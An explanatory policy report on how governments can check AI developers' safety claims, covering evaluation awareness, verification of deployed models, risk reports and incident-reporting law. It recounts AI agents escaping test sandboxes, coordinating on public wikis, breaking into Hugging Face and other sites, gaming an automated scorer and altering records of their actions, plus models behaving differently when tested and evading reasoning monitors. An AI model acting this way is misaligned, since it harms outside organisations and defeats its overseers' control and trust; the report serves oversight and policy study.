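How often a model mentions being tested doesn't reliably show how often it recognises a test. Forkast reported that when Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined GPT-5.6 Sol, the model mentioned being tested in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests, or recognised just as many and mentioned fewer. Researchers with access to a model's internal activity have a better chance of telling which happened. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that, in all six models it covered, a simple classifier could use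 this activity to distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts.

Access to a model's internals can also help testers correct for behavior that changes during tests. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a model to act differently when tested, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved as it did with real users. Testers without that access can try changing the prompt, but the wording matters. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), researchers used a model that produced a marker when a prompt seemed to be a test. Telling the model it was not being evaluated almost eliminated the marker, while telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect.

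Declining to give a verdict is sometimes the most useful thing a tester can do. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. A government that has promised a decision within 30 days may find it hard to withhold a verdict.

### Is the tested model the one in use?

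A sound test can still mislead if the company then deploys a different version from the one tested. Companies often have ordinary reasons to train a model further, compress it to reduce running costs, or adjust its instructions and filters. *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* says that Claude Mythos had already improved substantially since UK AISI first tested it, so the institute's first scores understated the later version's capabilities.

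When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a score that put Llama 4 Maverick second on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote between answers from two unnamed models. That score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, which was different from the version people could download. Meta's announcement called the tested version experimental, but LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer. The released version ranked 32nd when it joined the leaderboard. Outsiders could discover this because anyone could enter the public model in the same contest, but only the government can repeat a classified test.

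*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes a general problem with paying for a named model. The customer receives only text, and the provider might be running a smaller model, a compressed copy, a retrained variant or another model entirely. Officials could check in three main ways.

One way to check which model a provider is running is to compare outputs. Models give varied answers to the same question, so one reply proves little, but over many replies each model has its own statistical pattern. *API-TAIL* (2026) tested a method based on these patterns on 143,955 responses from commercial services. Honest providers run the same model with different settings, and a useful check must not mistake those differences for fraud. The method's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% across 26 honest services. When a provider secretly answered 10% of requests with another model, the method detected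 the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of the 16 cases tested.

These rates are good enough to justify questioning a company, but not accusing it of deception. The honest services were running two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, which anyone can download to see how they normally answer. For a closed model, officials would have to save a large set of answers during the original test or keep access to the tested version. Even then, a match would show only that the two models write alike, and retraining on one dangerous subject might hardly affect answers about anything else. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) also warns that checks based only on outputs are often not very robust against realistic substitutions.

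Officials could instead take a fingerprint of the weights, a short string of characters that a standard cryptographic function computes from a file of any size. Changing a single number in the file produces a different string, and the chance of two different files matching by accident is negligible. A government could keep the string from the tested model and compare it later without holding the weights. Software companies already use such fingerprints every day. A match proves that two files are identical, but it doesn't show that the company is using that file to answer customers. To confirm that, someone independent would have to see the calculation done on the company's working systems. A mismatch doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, since harmless compression would also cause one.

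Hardware attestation is meant to link the file to a particular machine. A chip in the machine records what software has been loaded and signs the record with a secret key built in by the chip's manufacturer. An outsider can check the signature. If the record includes the fingerprint of the tested model's weights, it shows that this machine loaded that model. Manufacturers already sell processors and AI chips with this feature. The check has no simple error rate, because its reliability depends on whether anyone has found a flaw in the chip or tampered with it. The company being checked usually controls the building where the chip is. Officials would also need to know they had a complete list of the machines serving the model.

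No existing arrangement combines these checks well enough to rule out deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit, of which only the highest would give that degree of confidence. In January 2026 they judged that the top two levels were not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

In the meantime, governments can more simply require every finding to list the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions change, as Brundage and colleagues propose. A test report could give the fingerprint of the weights, the filters and instructions in use, and the tools the model had access to. If the company changed any of them, it would have to tell the government, and officials could decide whether to test again. Officials would still depend on the company to report the change, but the company could no longer cite the old result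 for the changed system.

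## Safety frameworks, system cards and risk reports

Most officials learn about safety tests only from documents that the developer writes, which also contain the developer's judgement of whether the results were good enough. In a safety framework, a company sets out in advance which capabilities would worry it and what it would do about them. A system card accompanies a new model and reports its tests and safeguards. A risk report is broader and gives the company's argument for how much danger its models pose with safeguards in place, and why it considers that danger acceptable.

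Anthropic publishes all three kinds of document. Its framework is the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The version that took effect in July covers four dangers: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and AI that automates research. For each danger, the company describes a threshold, its plans for models that cross it, and what it thinks the whole industry should do.

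The system card comes out with each release. Anthropic (2026) published one in June for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, with sections on training data, crowd workers, safeguards, outside testing and the evaluations that the framework calls for. Risk reports appear every three to six months, regardless of releases, and cover the company's activities as a whole, including some models that only its staff use.

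### From a threshold to a decision

Specialists at Anthropic assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues look for gaps in it. The chief executive and the "responsible scaling officer", the employee in charge of the framework, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about deployment. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. The board and the trust have to approve the report only if the company's case relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that its models add little to the danger that other companies' models already create.

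Anthropic therefore writes the threshold, chooses the tests, interprets the results and makes the decision. It usually gives its verdict in a phrase such as "low" or "very low", which nobody has defined precisely. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its Mythos 5 system card, changing the alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match a later section. In August, it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models to "low" because of incidents during cybersecurity tests. This tells a government that the company has become less confident, but not whether the risk has doubled or increased a hundredfold.

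### What California requires

Until recently, companies published these documents voluntarily. *California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) made some of them compulsory. It covers "frontier developers", defined as those that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue (including affiliates) exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

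| What the developer must provide | Which developers | Who sees it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety framework | Large | The public | Reviewed yearly; material changes published within 30 days |
| Basic facts about a model, such as its intended uses and restrictions | All | The public | By the time the developer deploys the model |
| Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Large | The public | By the time the developer deploys the model |
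| Summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Anthropic uses the same phrase in its framework for something vaguer and more extreme, so an official comparing a risk report with a legal filing can't assume that the phrase means the same thing in both.

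The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including its thresholds, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use. California doesn't set the thresholds and hasn't settled how detailed a framework should be. Ziosi and colleagues count the level of detail among the important choices in carrying out the law.

Under SB 53, a system card can serve as the transparency report if it contains the required information. A company must publish the report when it makes a model available to a third party for use, so a model that stays inside the company doesn't trigger the requirement. Anthropic has such a model, called Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and which it has no plans to release. The public knows about Model 2 because Anthropic described it in a risk report. SB 53 alone would not have required Anthropic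 to tell the public anything about the model, and would have required it to give state officials only a summary of any risk assessment.

Those summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. A developer may also redact its public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

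Outsiders may not be able to tell which companies the law covers, since developers rarely publish how much computing power they used. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions, and it must consider whether anyone other than the developer can verify who meets them.

### The European model report

In the European Union, the main document is the Safety and Security Model Report, which goes to the regulator, the EU AI Office. A company that signs up to the safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) must submit the report before placing a model on the market. According to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the report has to explain how the company identified, analysed and reduced systemic risks, the EU's term for the large-scale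 dangers of the most capable models. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest statement yet of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models.

Developers must comply with the EU AI Act, but following the code is voluntary. They can show that they comply in some other way, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). If the European Commission's staff doubt a statement in a report, they can demand more information or access to the model.

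### One claim, from threshold to verdict

In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, Anthropic concluded that its models' contribution to the risk of individuals or small groups making known chemical or biological weapons was "very low but not negligible".

A model crosses the threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. The developer can still sell such a model, but under Anthropic's standard it should make a strong argument that neither use of its products nor theft of the model's weights will make these people significantly more likely to succeed.

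The evidence about capability included a controlled trial in which participants had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. One group could use the internet, and the other had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Graders from Deloitte, a consulting firm, scored the first group's plans at 25% on average and the second group's at 63%, about 2.5 times as high. Anthropic's threshold for requiring stronger protections was 2.8 times. Every plan still had critical failures.

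The apparent pass is uncertain because Anthropic reported the 63% with a margin of plus or minus 13 points, and the top of that range would be about three times the control group's score. The trial also tested Claude Opus 4 rather than Claude Opus 4.6, which was the company's most capable model at the time of the report. Anthropic applies its stronger protections to its best models anyway, so it reserves these expensive trials for weaker models that might not need those protections. That is a sensible way to choose safeguards, but it left officials with no direct measurement of how much the best model would help a novice.

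Cheaper tests of newer models suggested the opposite. On two long virology tasks, the best scores from Anthropic's models were 0.89 and 0.91, above the company's cutoff of 0.8. On a set of virology questions with images, Opus 4.6 scored 48%, compared with 22% for human experts. Anthropic concluded that its best models might meet the threshold, but said it was highly uncertain.

The argument for low risk then had to rely on the safeguards, especially classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic paid up to $45,000 to anyone who found a new universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the classifiers on almost any question in the field. More than 100 people a month took part. The company knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak since May 2025, but acknowledged being slower than it had hoped to fix the ones that testers found privately.

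Readers of the public version couldn't follow the whole argument. Anthropic removed an entire subsection on its safeguards, an appendix, an item in the list of recent changes, and some details about jailbreaks and how it vets customers who are exempt from the classifiers. It also listed eight ways an attacker might get sustained help from a model, but redacted the seventh. Anthropic marked these removals and mostly gave public safety as the reason, which is plausible for a section on weapons. But readers can't tell how worrying the seventh route is.

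Under the July version of the framework, at least 200 employees receive the full text of a risk report. The board and the trust also receive the report, as do outside reviewers when there is an external review. The framework's distribution rules don't mention any government. METR (2026) used non-public material to review the February report's section on automated research, but didn't review the section on weapons.

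### What the February report missed

Even the full version would have misled readers, because Anthropic's February list of people who could use its models without the blocking classifiers left out about 50,000 contractors who rated and tested the models. The list included up to 10,000 people at a life sciences company, users of a product for people with US security clearances, and a few hundred others. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the company disclosed the omission in its August risk report.

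The classifiers had not run on the contractors' platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so nobody reviewing the logs would have noticed. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of them lacked screening that could stop even the less sophisticated attackers that Anthropic worries about.

Anthropic then had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, search the contractors' side of the conversations. Of the 1,197 transcripts the model flagged as high risk, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk. Even so, it raised its February verdict from "very low" to "low", partly because finding one such gap made it more likely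 that there were others.

An outside reviewer with the unredacted February report would probably have made the same mistake as Anthropic, which hadn't considered the contractors' platforms a source of risk. To find the gap, someone had to send a forbidden request through every route into the model and see whether the classifiers blocked it. Anthropic already ran this test on its own service and on Amazon's and Google's clouds. An inspector who asked for a complete list of routes might have spotted the missing one.

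The August report also contains a review by Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's own models. Anthropic gave it access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft left out or over-redacted anything. Mythos 5 responded that Anthropic had entirely removed one of the most informative incidents about how well its models were aligned. Anthropic called the criticism fair and published it, but kept the redaction. Outsiders therefore learned that something important was missing, but the review was not independent verification because Anthropic controls the model.

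### How well companies keep their word

Other companies' records are harder to examine, because few have described their own failures in this much detail. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues used public evidence to score 16 companies on the voluntary commitments that companies began making to the White House in 2023. OpenAI came first with 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where 11 scored zero. A zero meant that the researchers had found no public evidence of such protection, so a company with excellent security that it never discussed would have scored the same as one with none.

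The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford researchers help to run, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their models and business. In the December 2025 edition the average was about 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The researchers had introduced new questions and added companies, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that every company disclosed less. A high score means that outsiders have more to examine, not that a company's models are safe.

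Companies have sometimes published system cards late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later, explaining that the first release had been experimental. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

SB 53 would rule out only one of these excuses. It defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, so the developer's opinion of the model doesn't matter. But under the law, sharing a model with others mainly to develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deploying it. A developer could try to describe an early public release that way, and the state would have to decide whether people were testing the model or simply using it.

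### Promises that a company can rewrite

Anthropic made an unusually strong promise in its first framework, in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company would pause development and deployment if its models reached the next danger level before it had adequate protections. The original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

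Anthropic dropped the promise on 24 February 2026. In its new framework, the company argues that the danger depends on what all developers do. It says that if one developer paused while the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Firstpost reported that Anthropic also cited stronger competition and the lack of effective regulation. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

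Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and says it can't commit to following those recommendations if others don't. It also publishes a safety roadmap with what it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. It still promises that if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. But it expects that it often won't know enough about its competitors to tell whether such conditions apply.

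thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company closely believe it broke its word. Anthropic kept many of its procedural commitments and added some, so the people who concluded that safety commitments from any AI company are worthless went too far. Its argument about competition is also serious, since a pause by one company might achieve little. But competition was the most likely reason the promise would be tested, and by its own account, Anthropic changed the policy before the situation it feared had arisen. Withdrawing a promise openly is better than breaking it in secret, but a government that had relied on this one would have lost it just as it became more likely to matter.

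A company can also keep a safety commitment but change the threshold that triggers it. In May 2026, Anthropic changed its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons from models that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. In August the company reported that its models might give such attackers significant help but did not meet the new threshold. Anthropic (2026) said the change was meant to track the danger more accurately. That may be right, since a model could help attackers without removing their main obstacle. However, thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, worries that the new wording ignores other routes to a weapon, and argues that companies should honour a threshold even when they think crossing it is harmless. Otherwise, a threshold restrains a company only when the company already agrees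 that it should stop.

Anthropic issued five versions of its framework between February and July 2026. Some changes strengthened oversight. In April the company gave the trust the power to request an external review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers, though the trust had not requested a review of the August report.

SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its published framework and forbids materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. But the developer can weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A government that needs a threshold to stay fixed therefore has to put it in a law or in an agreement that the company can't amend alone.

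### What a written record is good for

Anthropic had published its commitment to pause, so critics could accuse the company of abandoning it. If a company has never said when it would pause, critics have no such commitment to compare its conduct with.

Precise commitments are the most useful. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and that some of them had left out basic elicitation techniques. It then extended the interval to six months. The delay was trivial, and the company had reasons for the extension, but outsiders could see both the lapse and the looser rule that followed. They could not have seen either if the company had only promised to test models "regularly".

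The August risk report contains many statements of this kind. For instance, Anthropic describes which of its staff's AI sessions it monitors automatically and says that researchers read roughly 50 flagged sessions a week. An auditor could compare that with the company's records, and an employee who knew it was false could challenge a specific sentence. Because the law requires developers to keep unredacted copies, investigators could also check years later whether a company had used a redaction to hide something embarrassing.

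The August report persuaded thezvi, who had doubted the value of risk reports, that Anthropic was revealing a lot it didn't have to, as long as it wasn't leaving out the worst. But readers can't tell whether a company that reports no failures has had none or hasn't looked for them, so the most candid developer may look more dangerous than the rest.

Officials can reduce that unfairness by asking every developer about a failure that one of them has disclosed. Anthropic said it disclosed the classifier gap partly so that other companies would check for the same problem. A regulator could ask each company whether its filters run on contractors' traffic, and request the test results to confirm it.

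## Reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers

An incident report describes something that went wrong, such as a model breaking into a system it was never meant to reach, whereas a risk report describes what a company thinks could go wrong. Officials can therefore learn from an incident report that an earlier reassurance was mistaken. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all confirmed that their models had entered real outside systems during tests. California's reporting law didn't cover the best-known case, and the public learned of another from outside researchers.

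### From an alert to a published report

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company handles a possible incident. The first alert may come from automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. Staff decide whether the event counts as an AI safety incident, how severe it is and which internal teams need to know. A response team then contains the problem and looks for the cause. The company also considers whether any law requires it to report the incident and, if so, sends the details to the authorities.

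The company itself decides whether to report an event. Officials usually hear about one only if the company's monitoring detected it, the person on duty took it seriously, and someone concluded that it met a legal definition.

Under California law, developers report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. The law, as reproduced by CounselStack, requires the date of the event, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer can amend the report later. Members of the public can also file reports, but the office has to review only those from developers. Ziosi and colleagues write that California still has to decide, among other things, how to sort this information.

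Most of what the office receives will stay private, because the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The office must produce an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with the information anonymised and combined, so readers may learn how many incidents there were but not which companies had them. The first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

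### What counts, and by when

The table compares the two state laws with the voluntary EU code of practice.

| Rules | What counts as an incident | Who must be told | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury caused by loss of control of a model, or by theft of or tampering with its weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
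| SB 53, emergencies | An incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours after discovery |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Largely the same list as California's | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days after the company becomes aware |
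| EU code of practice | A serious cybersecurity breach | The same | 5 days |
| EU code of practice | A death | The same | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | The same | 15 days |

The starting point of each deadline matters as much as its length. An analysis for the California Legislature describes the limit as 15 days from the incident, but the law counts from the day the developer discovers it. A company that takes seven months to notice an incident can therefore still report it on time. Companies can't report incidents they don't know about, so counting from the incident would be unworkable, but counting from discovery gives them little legal reason to look harder.

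California's definitions also set a high threshold. A catastrophic risk has to involve mass casualties or more than $1 billion of damage, so a model could break into a company and cost it millions of dollars without meeting that part of the definition. Only the category for deception clearly covers a near miss, and the developer has to judge whether the deception made a catastrophe materially more likely.

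### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, announced on 16 July 2026 that someone had broken into its systems. The intruders were AI agents that OpenAI was testing. OpenAI's later technical report traces the first signs of trouble to May.

OpenAI ran the agents in environments that were supposed to be sealed off from the open internet. On 8 May, an agent with an impossible task tried to get out. Later that month, agents discovered they could leave each other messages through an internal software tool, and by 26 May some had used it to get online. An internal team noticed both things around that time.

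On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to a test of hacking ability and advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. In early July the agents' activity knocked the internal tool offline, and responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it knew about and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

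AI agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack on its own systems, as OpenAI acknowledged in its first public statement. According to thezvi's *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, it had also reported the attack to the authorities before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer worried about its own data. A separate alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to stolen credentials, which matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July.

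That was quick once OpenAI had made the connection, but almost eight weeks had passed since its staff first saw agents getting online without permission. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response didn't understand the significance of the message board when they dealt with the outage in July. The company had been training research agents while the first message board was in use, and those agents built the new one on 8 July.

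### Anthropic searches its records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The review began on 23 July, and by the next day the company had found three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems, the earliest in April. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left the connection open.

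Anthropic stopped its cyber tests on the first day of the review. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. Neither of the two organisations it had managed to reach had noticed anything, so the incidents might have gone undiscovered without Anthropic's review.

The first search also missed a fourth break-in, from January, which Anthropic found in August while gathering transcripts for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had a Claude model review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

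Finding all four is encouraging but weak evidence that the search was complete. If the search missed half of incidents at random, it would still have found these four about one time in 16. They may also have been easier to find than other incidents, since Anthropic knew what they looked like. A better check would be to let an outsider hide a few hundred realistic examples in the records and count how many the search missed.

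Other companies were disclosing incidents at the same time. According to the newsletter writer Gravestein, Meta reported one involving an unreleased model on 6 August, and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI reported one the next day. UK AISI had reported its own on 4 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Google confirmed in September that its models had also entered companies' systems.

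### The sites that OpenAI had not disclosed

On 4 September, Seetharaman and Satter's *Exclusive-OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* reported that OpenAI's agents had also turned a German-language wiki for programmers into a message board. A group of researchers including Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, had found more than 15,000 edits there while searching the web for unauthorised agents. The agents had shared ways to cheat on tasks, get round OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing. When the wiki's moderator began deleting pages in June, the agents made backups.

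These agents were working on a web research test that gave them controlled access to the internet, so they hadn't needed to escape, according to Willison (2026) in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. Fortune (2026) reports that the activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, and that the researchers concluded employees had probably found the agents and shut them down.

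Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks. Four people said that colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted attempts to widen the company's investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation, and said the wiki was unrelated to Hugging Face and so didn't belong in that report.

Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that independent researchers had identified at least 12 more sites by 9 September. They included a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, where agents had made close to 30 edits between May and July. Some agents had used other people's exposed access keys to get data from an FBI crime statistics site, although the data was public. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had targeted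 four other organisations, but The Record reported that the company hadn't named them.

OpenAI then confirmed its role in the wiki incident. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, the company had treated the Hugging Face attack as a security incident because it affected the security of OpenAI and others, but had treated the wiki as an example of misalignment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* accepts that the distinction is real. A stolen credential and a page of odd messages are different problems. But OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack within a day of identifying it, and disclosed the wiki incident only after outsiders had published it.

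On 16 September, OpenAI released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports on concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company also began introducing a new way for staff to report safety issues internally. The six reports give officials examples that no law clearly required OpenAI to publish. However, the framework is voluntary, and OpenAI decides which cases meet its criteria.

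### Which duties applied

The table brings together the four incidents with the fullest public dates.

| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed | When the public learned | Duty to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face first; OpenAI made the connection on 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | Not covered by SB 53; possibly 5 days under the EU code |
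| OpenAI's models on the German wiki | From May | The moderator by June, OpenAI some weeks before September, researchers in late August | 4 September | None that clearly fits |
| Three break-ins by Anthropic's models | From April | Anthropic, 24 July | 30 July | Probably not SB 53; possibly 5 days under the EU code |
| Fourth break-in by an Anthropic model | January | Anthropic, August | September | Probably not SB 53; possibly 5 days under the EU code |

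Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California's law didn't cover the attack on Hugging Face, even though the law had been in force for months. Nobody died, and the damage was far less than $1 billion. The law's deception category comes closest to covering the attack, because METR found that agents had worked on ways to falsify the records of their own actions. But the agents were mainly trying to fool an automated scorer. A company could reasonably argue that this wasn't the deception lawmakers had in mind, or that it didn't make a catastrophe materially more likely.

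The EU code fits the break-ins better, since a serious cybersecurity breach counts even when nobody is hurt. If the code applied to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's report was due by 25 July. It may not have applied, because the model that did most of the hacking was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The European Commission may have to decide how far the rules reach during its planned investigations. The Next Web points out that the wiki doesn't fit cleanly into any of the code's categories.

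Outsiders can't easily check whether any of these companies filed a report, because California keeps reports confidential and European ones go to officials. Anthropic's July post lists the organisations it notified, including its testing partner and the operators of a public software library, but doesn't mention any government.

California turned to its general powers instead. The attorney general opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that the state sued in November, alleging that the company's lack of safeguards had led to the attack. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents, but this one came four months after the break-in, whereas an incident report is meant to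 warn officials while they can still act.

In August, OpenAI urged California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In September, it asked Congress to require incident reporting, monitoring for misalignment, and prompt written notice whenever a model bypasses security controls, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026).

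The last of these would have helped in the Hugging Face case. Agents were getting round OpenAI's controls by 26 May, so even with a 15-day deadline, officials would have been notified around 10 June, a month before the attack. But it would probably have missed Anthropic's break-ins, where the connection was open by mistake and the models had no barrier to get round. It might also have missed the wiki incident, since those agents had permission to use the web. A duty to report any unauthorised action on somebody else's system would cover all of these incidents, but it would also produce many trivial reports, and an agency would need enough staff to sort them.

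### Investigations after the fact

OpenAI invited METR to study the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices between late July and mid-August. They received the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' unedited reasoning.

OpenAI described the agents as trying to cheat by finding the answers online, but the investigation led METR to conclude that they seemed more interested in learning how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it into marking impossible tasks as passed. Hiding the answers might not prevent a repeat, because it wouldn't remove that motive.

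METR took no fee, though it used roughly $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the period METR studied, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warning signs in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. METR's review also didn't cover OpenAI's handling of the investigation. Officials therefore can't learn from METR's findings why staff didn't act on the early warnings, which is probably what a regulator would most want to know.

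OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general account of the terms. METR said that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where it had marked a gap. It also admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. A government inspector with a legal right to enter would have less reason to worry about this.

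The evidence had weaknesses. METR relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, but it described these agents as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, the models had altered the record of some of their actions, though only on a small scale. When METR said that its data was incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied more. OpenAI still assembled the evidence, but an outsider was able to challenge the selection.

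Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. It runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it.

In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It withdrew that judgement in September, and now believes that its models were reckless and interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. In July it had also been somewhat reassured that its newest model stopped once it realised the target was real. But when researchers reran that model from points in the transcript, it continued the attack in most cases, so its decision to stop may have been luck.

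Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, which made the company look worse. But a reporting system that depends on a company's first classification would have recorded the incident as a configuration mistake. California lets developers amend a report they've filed, but that doesn't help if they initially decided there was nothing to report.

Better monitoring won't catch everything either. Anthropic tested new monitors that check a model's reasoning after the fact for signs of sabotage or recklessness. These would have missed the company's most worrying incident, because the model kept writing that it was in a simulation and the monitors treated this as true. But monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour.

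METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of bad behaviour in models. The Decoder reports that these could include retraining a model without part of its training data to see whether the behaviour disappears. Anthropic looked for a single cause in its own training and didn't find one.

### What an employee can report

When a company keeps quiet about an event that people inside it know about, officials may find out only through a whistleblower. The German wiki was apparently such a case, since people familiar with the matter described it to Reuters.

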